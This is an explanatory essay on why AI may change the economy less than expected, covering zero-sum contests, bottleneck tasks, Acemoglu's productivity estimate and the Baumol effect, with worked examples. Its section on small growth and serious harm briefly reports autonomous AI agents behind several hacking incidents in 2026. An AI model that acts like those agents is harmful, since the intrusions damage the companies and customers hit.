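# The case that AI will change the economy less than expected: zero-sum competition, bottlenecks and the historical record

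## What the sceptics claim, and what would count against them

Many economists and forecasters think, for overlapping reasons, that artificial intelligence (AI) could become extremely capable and still change the economy far less than the people who build it expect. Much paid work is competition, where better tools on both sides cancel out. Output also depends on whatever AI cannot do, so the slowest necessary step holds back the rest. And getting planning permission, running clinical trials and letting concrete set all take time that is hard to shorten. Different people have developed different parts of this case, and they disagree about how small the effect will be.

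The sceptics' claim about the economy is different from doubt about the technology itself. The writer Ramez Naam expresses the second kind of doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that AI manages far shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the well-known charts of its progress imply. If he is right, a better model could fix the problem, whereas the economic claim has to hold even if models improve. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) make the economic claim without doubting the technology in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and believe that an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but still answer their title question with "Probably not".

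Earlier sceptics often combined the two doubts. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, treated it as significant that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The essay's economic arguments have held up much better.

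In late 2026, AI capabilities are improving much faster than the US economy is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents (programs that carry out many-step work on their own) on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. US output grew by about 2.4% over the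 year to September.

### What the terms measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year, and real GDP is that value adjusted for inflation. GDP includes the price of a barber's haircut but excludes a free haircut from a sister.

The 2.4% is the average of four quarterly growth rates for US real GDP, all at annual rates. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) gives 0.5% for the fourth quarter of 2025. Financial Express's *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) gives 2.5% and 2.2% for the first two quarters of 2026, and The Rio Times's *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) gives 4.3% for the third. Growth was similarly high in the third quarter of 2025, at 4.4%, just before it slowed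 to 0.5%.

GDP also counts spending on AI before anyone gets any use out of it, so a data centre adds to output while it is still under construction. In dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, attributes the strong summer growth to a "rampant AI boom" and some strengthening elsewhere. He expects growth to depend increasingly on investment.

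Two other measures help distinguish building AI from benefiting from it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A baker who goes from 40 to 60 loaves an hour raises her labour productivity by half, whether she found a better method or bought a second oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all the labour and capital used, so only the better method raises it, because the second oven counts as an input. TFP growth is the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain.

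Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Machines that changed office work and construction as much as steam changed weaving and haulage would qualify, while a chatbot that drafts a tenant's letters falls well short. Ramani and Wang judge AI only by its observed economic effect, so by their standard a system could pass every professional exam and still not be transformative.

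Explosive growth is a narrower idea. It means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) require a year's output to exceed 130% of the highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. At that pace the economy doubles about every two and a half years and produces thirty times as much after 13 years.

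An activity is zero-sum if one party's gain is another's loss, and negative-sum if its costs leave the parties and bystanders worse off overall. Two neighbours who argue over a strip of garden are in a zero-sum dispute, which becomes negative-sum once both hire lawyers. Ramani and Wang borrow two examples from the journalist Callum Williams. A resident who wants to block a building project can use GPT-4 to produce a 1,000-page objection in five minutes that somebody then has to answer. Lawyers who once kept a large deal to 15 pages, because retyping was a nuisance, can draft for a thousand unlikely events and argue over them for weeks. GDP counts both neighbours' legal fees as output, so it can rise while the clients are no better off.

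### Levels and rates

Growth rates are easy to misjudge, so Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly rate. If income is N times as high after T years, the yearly rate is N^(1/T) − 1. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6%.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years (today = 1) |
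|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | about 2,600 |

These figures assume that growth reaches its full rate in the first year. Moll and Imas point out that after a slow start, growth must be faster in the remaining years. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes 6.1% a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes nearly 25% a year. In a passage that appears in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, the economist Matt Clancy equates ten years of 20% growth with about 90 years of progress at the 20th century's pace.

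A level effect makes the economy richer once, while a growth effect makes it grow faster year after year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relays an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over 20 years, this large gain adds a modest amount to annual growth, just under 0.9 percentage points, and then the boost ends.

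### Four things "not much" can mean

Sceptics who say that AI will not do much for the economy may mean that it will add little to measured GDP, that it will do little for human welfare, that its effects will take longer than expected, or that it will not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in growth. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others.

The sceptics disagree widely about measured GDP. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) reports an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%, which they call extremely unlikely. Several years of 4% growth that economists could trace to AI would show that Acemoglu's estimate was too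 low and support theirs. Moll and Imas have also bet money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Growth of 12% in 2032 would not lose them the bet, but it would count heavily against their argument.

Fast growth should count against the GDP claim only if it lasts several years, comes with rising total factor productivity, and happens in a country that is already rich. Poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up. Tamay Besiroglu offers this as a precedent in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Clancy in Asterisk, but those countries could copy machines and methods that already existed.

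Welfare can grow faster or slower than GDP. Moll and Imas concede that GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI. For example, a free tutor who is as good as a paid one adds almost nothing to it. Both those who doubt that AI will improve lives and those who disagree therefore need other evidence. Longer healthy lives would count, as would more free time at the same income. It would also count if people demanded large sums to give up AI, though this evidence can mislead when the users are competing with each other. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. A team racing against rivals might give up that much even if everyone's gains cancelled out. Users with no rivals, such as patients, would provide stronger evidence.

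Some sceptics claim that the effects will be large but slow. Conversable Economist expects changes on the scale of that 19% to take a few decades, and Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. This view is compatible with explosive growth eventually. It would be refuted if AI were doing a large share of the work in nursing, construction and shops, as well as in programming, by the early 2030s. Counts of users or licences would not show that. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50 to 70% of tasks.

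The sceptics' remaining claim is that AI will not set off growth that feeds on itself. In the feedback that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, extra output pays for more AI workers and more research, which raise output more than proportionally, so each doubling of output takes less time than the last. A series of such doublings across the whole economy would refute the sceptics outright, but nobody has observed one. The closest evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which covers only AI research. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up there to the use of AI and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

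That deserves some weight, but there are strong reasons to discount it. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the case for a speed-up. A single doubling of pace is also what one would expect from a very good tool. To count against the sceptics, the pace would have to keep rising. Human judgment still looks hard to replace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

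### Small growth and serious harm

Ramani and Wang infer from their hurdles that catastrophe is also unlikely, since an uncontrollable AI would have to clear the same ones. This inference is weak because an attacker needs only one unguarded system, whereas explosive growth requires almost every part of the economy to speed up. Autonomous AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, as The Indian Express notes, and US growth that year was ordinary. Moll and Imas list destructive cyber incidents among the things that could keep growth low, so low growth could be partly a result of such harm.

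Averages can also hide who loses. Whatever the cause, labour's share of US output fell despite steady growth, reaching 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

### Who argues what

In an influential 2021 report, Tom Davidson tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, but caution against putting much confidence in that figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year.

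Ramani and Wang start from the historical record, in which trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. Besiroglu replies that growth has sped up before, with farming and again with industry. Clancy distrusts models when economists apply them so far beyond the experience they were built to explain. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes Ben Jones of Northwestern University, who reviewed Davidson's report, as saying that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do". In the same article, the economist Samuel Hammond points to the effort it already takes a frontier economy to keep growing at 3%.

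Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within 15 years requires five conditions to hold at the same time: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what AI automates, buyers and investors for the extra output, no ruinous cyber incidents, and explosive technological progress from automated research. Their list does not include zero-sum competition. Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, comes closest to making it central to the sceptics' case.

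## Theory: competition in which gains cancel out

In the textbook account of growth, 100 farmers feed a country until better methods let 50 of them grow the same amount of food. The other 50 go to work in factories, so the country has washing machines as well as food. *Capitalism in the age of robots* (Turner, 2018) describes a different outcome, in which 25 of the former farmers become criminals and the other 25 join the police to protect the remaining farmers from them. Farming is twice as productive and everybody is busy, but people have nothing new to enjoy.

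Turner borrows the word "distributive" from the economist Roger Bootle for work that mostly settles who gets what. His examples include divorce lawyers, tax accountants and the officials who check on them, advertisers who push one brand over another, much financial trading, and the lobbyists and think tanks on either side of a political question. Hackers and the security experts who keep them out are the modern version of his criminals and police. He also includes parts of plainly useful jobs. A degree teaches people things, for example, but it also shows employers that its holder could get into a good university. He does not want to abolish any of this work, and says it has made up a significant part of his own career.

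*The Zero-Sum Economy*, a shorter version of the argument published by Project Syndicate, suggests that work is of this kind if more skill, effort and technology on one side cannot raise human welfare, given what the other side is putting in. For example, a gifted fundraiser may find it deeply satisfying to win donations for a charity she loves. But if the money would otherwise have gone to another charity with an equally devoted fundraiser, their efforts have only changed which charity receives it.

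Turner expects AI to affect this work differently from ordinary production. When machines take over tasks in a warehouse, the number of warehouse jobs eventually falls, because people want only so many parcels. A lawyer, however, wants to be better prepared than the lawyer on the other side. If AI finds every relevant precedent in seconds, both may research each case more intensively, and Turner thinks there may be "literally no limit to how much processing power lawyers will use". Junior staff who did the searches could lose their jobs while the top lawyers keep theirs. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), a preprint, models this sort of rivalry by separating routine effort that AI boosts, such as summarising precedents, from creative effort, such as devising a new litigation strategy.

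The rules for calculating GDP give odd results for distributive work. Legal fees add to real GDP when households pay them but not when companies do, because a company either earns less profit, which offsets the lawyer's income, or raises its prices, which shows up as inflation. Statisticians generally leave crime out of GDP and value police work at cost. GDP therefore rises when farmers become criminals and police, though by less than if they had become factory workers.

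Turner expects machines to be able to do nearly all of today's work within 50 to 100 years, so his argument doesn't rest on doubt about the technology. He thinks faster technical progress could lower measured productivity growth by moving more people into jobs where productivity is low or gains cancel out. He also doubts that GDP will remain a good guide to welfare, since even drugs that let everyone live to 100 without disease would make up only a tiny part of GDP once their patents expired. His case is therefore more about how much better off people will be than about how fast GDP will grow.

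### Why cheaper effort may save nothing

A contest is a competition for a prize of fixed value, and its outcome depends on each contestant's effort relative to her rivals'. Economists often use Gordon Tullock's version, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. If she makes 60% of the effort, she wins 60% of the time.

Suppose that the neighbours who disagree over a strip of garden, Ana and Ben, go to court, and that the strip is worth V. Ana puts in x units of effort, Ben puts in y, and each unit costs c. Ana's average gain is

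V × x/(x + y) − c × x

She adds effort until one more unit would raise her expected winnings by exactly what it costs, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = c. Ben has the same problem with x and y swapped, so they choose equal effort. With y = x, the condition becomes V/(4x) = c, so each of them exerts V/(4c) units. At a cost of c per unit, each spends V/4, regardless of the value of c.

Suppose the strip is worth £40,000 and an hour of a lawyer's time costs £100. Ana and Ben each buy 100 hours, so together they spend £20,000. Dissipation, the share of the prize's value that the contestants spend competing for it, is 50%. Each wins half the time, and they could have had the same odds for free by tossing a coin.

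Now suppose AI cuts the cost of an hour's worth of legal work to £10. Each neighbour buys 1,000 hours' worth, ten times as much as before, so they each still spend £10,000 and their odds are unchanged. A baker whose costs fell by nine-tenths could sell cheaper bread or spend the savings on something else, but Ana and Ben get only more paperwork.

Each of them still has good reason to buy the tool. If only Ana has it, her chance of winning is 91% under the same equations, and both spend less because Ben can see that he will probably lose.

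| Who has the AI | Ana's effort (hours' worth) | Ben's effort (hours' worth) | Spending by each | Ana's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | £10,000 | 50% |
| Only Ana | about 330 | about 33 | about £3,300 | 91% |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | £10,000 | 50% |

While only Ana has the AI, her average gain after costs rises from £10,000 to about £33,000, and Ben's falls to about £330. When Ben buys it too, both return to £10,000. An economist who studied only Ana in the early months would correctly find that she benefited greatly from AI, but would badly overestimate the total benefit by assuming that everyone who later adopted the tool gained as much.

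A similar result holds when people compete by showing how good they are. In the preprint *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) study what share of the benefit people use up in sending costly signals, such as qualifications. Under a common assumption about costs, making the signal easier or harder to send does not change that share. In their simplest family of cases, the share equals β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality and σ measures how quickly the cost of signalling falls as true quality rises. In the usual textbook example, both equal 1, so people waste half the benefit.

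Under this formula, AI could still increase the waste if it helps weak candidates more than strong ones. That would narrow the strong candidates' cost advantage, which lowers σ. If σ fell from 1 to 0.25 while β stayed at 1, the waste would rise from 50% to 80%. A tool that widened the advantage would reduce the waste.

AI can also increase waste by attracting more contestants. Extending the calculation for Ana and Ben to n equal contestants gives total spending of V(n − 1)/n. Five applicants for a £40,000 grant would spend £6,400 each, or £32,000 in all. If AI made applications so easy to write that 20 people applied, each would spend only £1,900, but the total would rise to £38,000, or 95% of the prize. Frankel and Kartik derive the same fraction, (n − 1)/n, for one kind of signalling tournament, and find that waste also increases when there are fewer prizes.

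*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025), a preprint, applies similar reasoning to research assistants who hope for a place on a doctoral programme. AI lets them all produce more impressive work, but the number of places stays the same, so the same record gives them a smaller chance of admission. The assistants can end up worse off despite being more productive.

### Who else pays

Once both Ana and Ben had AI, neither was better or worse off than before. Their legal fight was already negative-sum, and it cost them as much as it had without AI. AI could make people worse off only through something this simple model leaves out.

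Somebody else may have to deal with the extra effort. Suppose that each hour's worth of legal argument costs the court £5 in reading time. Before AI, Ana and Ben bought 200 hours, which cost the court £1,000. With AI, they buy 2,000 hours' worth, which costs it £10,000. The full cost of the dispute rises from £21,000 to £30,000. If the court also gets an AI that reads at a tenth of the cost, its bill falls back to £1,000. The damage therefore depends on whether courts, planning offices and recruiters can adopt the tools as quickly as the people who write to them do.

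Cybersecurity has bystanders too, since customers suffer when someone steals a company's data. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a preprint that models attackers and defenders as contestants, finds that a defender can lose some of its initial advantage as it invests more, because its investment makes the attacker's AI more effective at the margin. Zhang's *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (2025) is another preprint. In the model, AI makes markets more transparent but also gives people new ways to profit from false information. Neither preprint measures the size of these effects.

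Some collective harms from AI involve no competition. The preprint *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes people who each save effort by using AI, but whose output degrades the data used to train later models. As in Turner's argument, sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off, but the model does not support his argument because the people in it are not competing.

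Contests can also do harm by attracting people who would otherwise have made something useful. Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1971 why the private reward can be much larger than the benefit to society. A trader who learns about a poor harvest a day before everyone else can make a fortune by buying grain, but his knowledge doesn't make the harvest any larger. He gains at the expense of whoever sold to him, and he may spend a great deal to get the news first.

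William Baumol argued in 1990 that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what their rules reward those people for doing. The same ambitious person might build a business in one country and seek favours at court in another. In 1991 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that countries with more engineering students tended to grow faster, while those with more law students tended to grow more slowly. This fits the theory but is weak evidence of cause, because growing industries also give students more reason to study engineering.

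Turner adds that AI might make distributive jobs more attractive. They often pay very well, and he expects them to survive automation better than most, so a bright student who worries about being replaced has two reasons to choose them. The economy's loss depends on what else could do the work she turns down. A good chemist who becomes a patent litigator is hard to replace today, but the economy would lose much less from her choice if AI could do the chemistry.

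### Products that raise GDP and lower welfare

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) warns that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may do more harm than good. He tries to estimate that harm, starting from an experiment in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students about TikTok and Instagram. On average, users would pay about $53 a month to keep using one of the apps, but they would also pay about $19 a month to get everyone they knew off it, which suggests that many used it because their friends did.

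Acemoglu infers that $53 of revenue comes with $19 of net harm, or 36 cents on the dollar. He then adds the revenues of the large social media and digital advertising companies, spending on computer security, and an assumed amount of spending by attackers, and gets about 2% of US GDP. Thirty-six per cent of that is 0.72% of GDP. The LessWrong post *contra acemoglu on ai* quotes his result as activities that raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. His published article misprints the loss as 0.072%. He calls the numbers merely suggestive and leaves them out of his main estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

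The LessWrong post objects that he gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh good ones, and that he leaves out the benefits of the good ones. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) makes a similar complaint and doubts that people feel trapped into using AI as they might with social media. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that many people use because it is fun.

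These are good objections to the 0.72%. Two others are that the revenues include the companies' sales outside the United States and that, as Acemoglu concedes, only part of digital advertising is manipulative. The students' answers still suggest that spending can be a poor measure of welfare. They put a high value on keeping an app that they would have paid to take away from everybody. People could likewise spend a lot on an AI tool that they would prefer nobody had.

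### What rivals can produce for everyone else

Ana and Ben's contest is wasteful partly because the formula ignores who actually owns the garden. If both put in equal effort, each wins half the time. A real court is supposed to do better than chance. When both sides research the case properly, the judge is more likely to see the deed or precedent that settles it, and other neighbours learn where they stand without having to sue. This benefit has to be weighed against the legal bills. Each extra hour of research probably adds less to it, since the first 20 hours will usually turn up more of what matters than the last 900.

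Signals can be worth their cost for a similar reason. Frankel and Kartik model employers who invest in their workers and invest better when they know each worker's ability. If everybody stopped signalling, workers would save money but employers would make worse investments. In the model, signalling leaves society as a whole better off when workers differ enough in ability, or when able workers can signal much more cheaply than others.

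In finance, the possible benefit is accurate prices, which help direct money to companies that can use it well. In the preprint *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) model investors who adopt similar AI systems and compete away one another's excess returns. Once all the investors have adopted AI, they earn nothing extra from it on balance but keep paying for it, and they spend more than is best for society. Prices become more accurate at first, but the market becomes more fragile. Meng and Chen call part of the paper empirical validation, but that part consists of simulations calibrated to market data, so it cannot show that AI has had these effects on real investors.

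A list of zero-sum jobs can easily mislead, because ordinary business competition can benefit customers even when the firms' gains cancel out. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a preprint, every firm automates in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but all expand equally, so none gains market share. The firms automate more than would be best in that model, but customers also get more goods for their money, and the paper explicitly does not claim that better AI lowers total welfare.

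Races to invent things can produce even more of lasting value. One example in *Performance Manipulation* is the ImageNet Challenge, in which teams competed to build software that recognises images. Only one team could come top, but the methods remained useful long afterwards. Some of the effort in such races is duplicated, and some goes into looking better on the test, but not every losing team's work is wasted.

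Turner accepts much of this. He says that many activities are partly creative and partly distributive, and that he would rather live in a world with competing brands and political causes than in one without them. But it is hard to tell how much of each job is creative and how much is distributive, and his figures don't show it. He cites an article by Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini that puts 17.6% of US jobs, with 30% of all pay, in management and administration. Those jobs probably involve a lot of zero-sum work, but also useful work such as making sure that a hospital has enough nurses.

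### How far contests would have to spread

A simple example shows how much work contests would have to absorb to cancel the gains from AI. Suppose that 20 of every 100 workers are in contests that produce nothing of value, and the other 80 each produce one useful unit. AI then doubles the output of each useful worker, so 40 of them can make the original 80 units. Useful output stays flat only if the other 40 all move into contests, which raises the contests' share of work from 20% to 60%.

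More generally, if useful workers become g times as productive, the gain cancels out when the share of workers in contests rises to 1 − 0.8/g.

| Productivity of useful work | Share of work in contests that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | 27% |
| 50% higher | 47% |
| Twice as high | 60% |
| Ten times as high | 92% |

The starting figure of 20% is only an assumption, but Turner's numbers give some idea of how fast the share might change. He reports that jobs in financial and business services firms rose from 15% to 18% of US employment in 20 years. Even if all of those jobs were zero-sum, a rise of 40 percentage points at that rate would take more than 260 years. A rise of seven points, enough to cancel a 10% gain, would take just under 50. Contests could therefore cancel much of the small improvement that Acemoglu expects from AI, but they would have to spread far faster than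 this to prevent a transformation.

Turner's own illustration is much milder. Zero-sum work grows from 20% to 30% of the economy over 25 years, while productivity rises by 2% a year in every activity. Growth in the things that matter to welfare slows to 1.46% a year. By the end, people have about 44% more of them, compared with 64% more if zero-sum work had stayed at 20%.

Measured growth in his example slows less, to 1.77%, because he assumes that GDP includes half of the zero-sum work. On the same assumption, if contestants also got twice as much done per hour, the move from 20% to 60% would raise GDP by about 56% without raising useful output. Contests are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that GDP growth reflects useful output than to expect GDP to grow very little.

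The value of the prizes also limits how far contests can spread. Ana would not knowingly spend £50,000 to win a garden worth £40,000, and in Tullock's model the contestants' total spending never exceeds the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), a preprint, finds that the limit can be tighter when rivals fight a series of battles. In a tug-of-war, which a contestant wins by getting a certain number of wins ahead, the side that falls behind becomes discouraged, and total effort stays below the prize by a fixed margin however long the contest could last. But if victory requires many consecutive wins, spending can approach the value of the prize.

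This limit makes the move to 60% harder. If contests now take 20% of income and contestants spend half of what they compete for, the prizes are worth 40% of income. If AI then attracts so many new contestants that together they spend the prizes' entire value, contests take 40% of income. If AI has also doubled productivity in the other 60%, useful output is still 50% higher than before.

Rules can lower the spending further. If the court allowed Ana and Ben no more than 200 hours' worth of argument each, AI would cut each side's bill from £10,000 to £2,000. The neighbours could also settle, and AI agents that bargained cheaply for them might make that easier. Turner thinks reforms of this kind can help a little, but that people will keep finding new ways to compete for status and income.

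His better answer to the limit is that the prizes may grow. As cars, clothes and meals get cheaper, people have more money left to compete for things that nobody can make more of, such as houses in the best streets. He notes that higher property values have pushed up wealth relative to income in rich countries over the last 50 years, and that rising land values explain nearly all of the increase in property values. But a higher house price is mostly a transfer from the buyer to the seller. The competition is wasteful only to the extent that it uses up people's time and effort, for instance when parents hire more tutors to get their children into the jobs that pay for such houses.

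Turner suggests that almost all human work might eventually be zero-sum. Output could still be high. In his picture of 2100, robots mine, build, cook, clean and perform surgery, while people compete over brands, elections and lawsuits. The 60% test depends on the assumption that useful goods need human workers, which would not hold in that world. Ana and Ben could spend every working day in court without reducing the supply of useful goods, unless their lawyers used computers and electricity that the robots needed.

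## Theory: growth held back by what is not automated

Turner's picture of 2100 depends on robots being able to do all useful work. If some necessary work still requires people, that work limits how much the economy can produce, however good machines become at everything else. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs somebody to turn patients in their beds. Much of the economists' case against explosive growth rests on this argument, which they have also quantified.

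### Acemoglu's estimate

Suppose a bakery spends 10% of its budget on deliveries, and a route planner makes each delivery 20% cheaper. The bakery's total costs fall by 10% × 20%, or 2%. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that much the same sum works for a whole economy. According to Hulten's theorem,

TFP gain = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

The theorem applies to small changes in competitive markets, where firms have already organised their work about as cheaply as they can. Reorganising that work after a small change therefore adds little to the gain.

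Acemoglu used the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years. He began with a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that AI could affect about 20% of work. Automating some of that work would cost more than it saved, so he also used an estimate by Maja Svanberg and colleagues that only 23% of the tasks they examined would be worth automating. For the savings, he averaged the results of two studies. In one, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40%, and in the other, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-service staff by 14%.

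| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 19.9% |
| Part of it worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Affected share of the economy (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% |
| Saving in total costs, since labour is a little over half of them | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The result is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because both studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn and check. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* lists some harder ones: diagnosing a cough, choosing whom to hire and teaching a class of teenagers. It is often unclear whether someone has done these well, so Acemoglu thinks AI can only imitate how the average person does them. Allowing for hard tasks lowers his ten-year estimate to 0.53%.

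Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel accept the formula but dispute the inputs. They put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure, according to the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Because the formula multiplies its inputs, fairly modest disagreements about them can produce a gap this large. As an illustration, using values that are not Aghion and Bunel's, suppose AI could affect 44% of work, 51% of this was worth automating and costs fell by 32%. Each number is only about 2.2 times Acemoglu's, but the gain over ten years would be about 7%.

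There are good reasons to use higher inputs in 2026. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, software that interprets images, and may be a poor guide to programs that write text and code. Both productivity studies tested early tools, and the customer-service assistant was older than ChatGPT. *contra acemoglu on ai* also objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. His 0.66% is best read as an estimate of what early chatbots could do for existing work.

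### What free tasks are worth

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when AI makes a large part of the economy almost free. The gain then depends on how well cheap tasks can replace expensive ones. A weak link is a task that output needs and that other tasks replace poorly. Michael Kremer named his O-ring theory of economic development after the 1986 Challenger accident, in which cold weather stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring and the space shuttle broke apart, although its other parts had worked. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) uses the iPhone as an example. Apple has to design, make, market and sell the phone and look after its buyers, and failing at any of these can destroy much of its value.

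The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, so a town with ten bus drivers gains nothing from an eleventh bus. At σ = 0.5, extra buses help a little, perhaps because drivers spend less time waiting for repairs. If σ were 1 or more, making a single task free would be enough to make output infinite, which is a good reason to think σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole.

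Suppose that tasks with a share s of total costs become free, and that the people and machines that used to do them move to the remaining tasks. Income then rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The formula comes from the price of a basket of tasks. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes free no longer adds to the basket's price, which falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)) of what it was. The same income then buys correspondingly more baskets.

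| Cost share of the tasks that become free | Income at σ = 0 (before = 1) | Income at σ = 0.5 (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so free software would make people only 2 to 4% richer. As the table shows, further automation raises income much more when many tasks are already automated. Going from 50% to 90% of tasks automated multiplies income by another 5 at σ = 0 and by another 25 at σ = 0.5, because more people and machines can concentrate on the few tasks that remain.

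The gain is much smaller if people cannot move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti leave out this movement in their own illustration, where the output of the remaining tasks stays fixed, which changes the exponent from 1/(1 − σ) to σ/(1 − σ). They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP, set σ at 0.3, and find that making all of it free raises GDP by only 18%. The 19% that Conversable Economist reports for half of all inputs fits the same formula with σ = 0.2.

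If the displaced accountants and programmers could all retrain as nurses and electricians, the 18% would become nearly 80%, and the 19% would become about 140%. Spread over 20 years, a gain of 140% adds about 4.4 percentage points a year to growth, compared with just under 0.9 when nobody moves. The actual gain would probably be somewhere in between, since some people would retrain quickly, others slowly, and many would retire first. The small percentages therefore apply before the labour market has adjusted, so they are a poor guide to what AI could do over several decades.

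### The Baumol effect

When some tasks get cheaper and people still need the rest, they spend a growing share of their money on the rest. William Baumol noticed this in the performing arts. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' wages have to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. This pattern, called the Baumol effect, pulls down overall growth because a rising share of spending goes to sectors whose productivity grows slowly.

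In a hypothetical country, half the workers make furniture and half look after old people, and people want furniture and care in fixed proportions. Productivity grows by 10% a year in furniture and 1% a year in care, and output grows by 5.3% in the first year. As furniture needs fewer workers, the rest move into care. After ten years, care employs 70% of workers and output growth has slowed to 3.5%. After 30 years, care employs 93% and growth is 1.6%. Growth slows because furniture becomes a small part of the economy, even though its productivity still rises by 10% a year.

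The effect occurs only if σ is below 1. If people willingly replaced care with furniture, spending would shift towards furniture as it got cheaper, and growth would speed up. We can therefore look at how spending changed on something that became extremely cheap.

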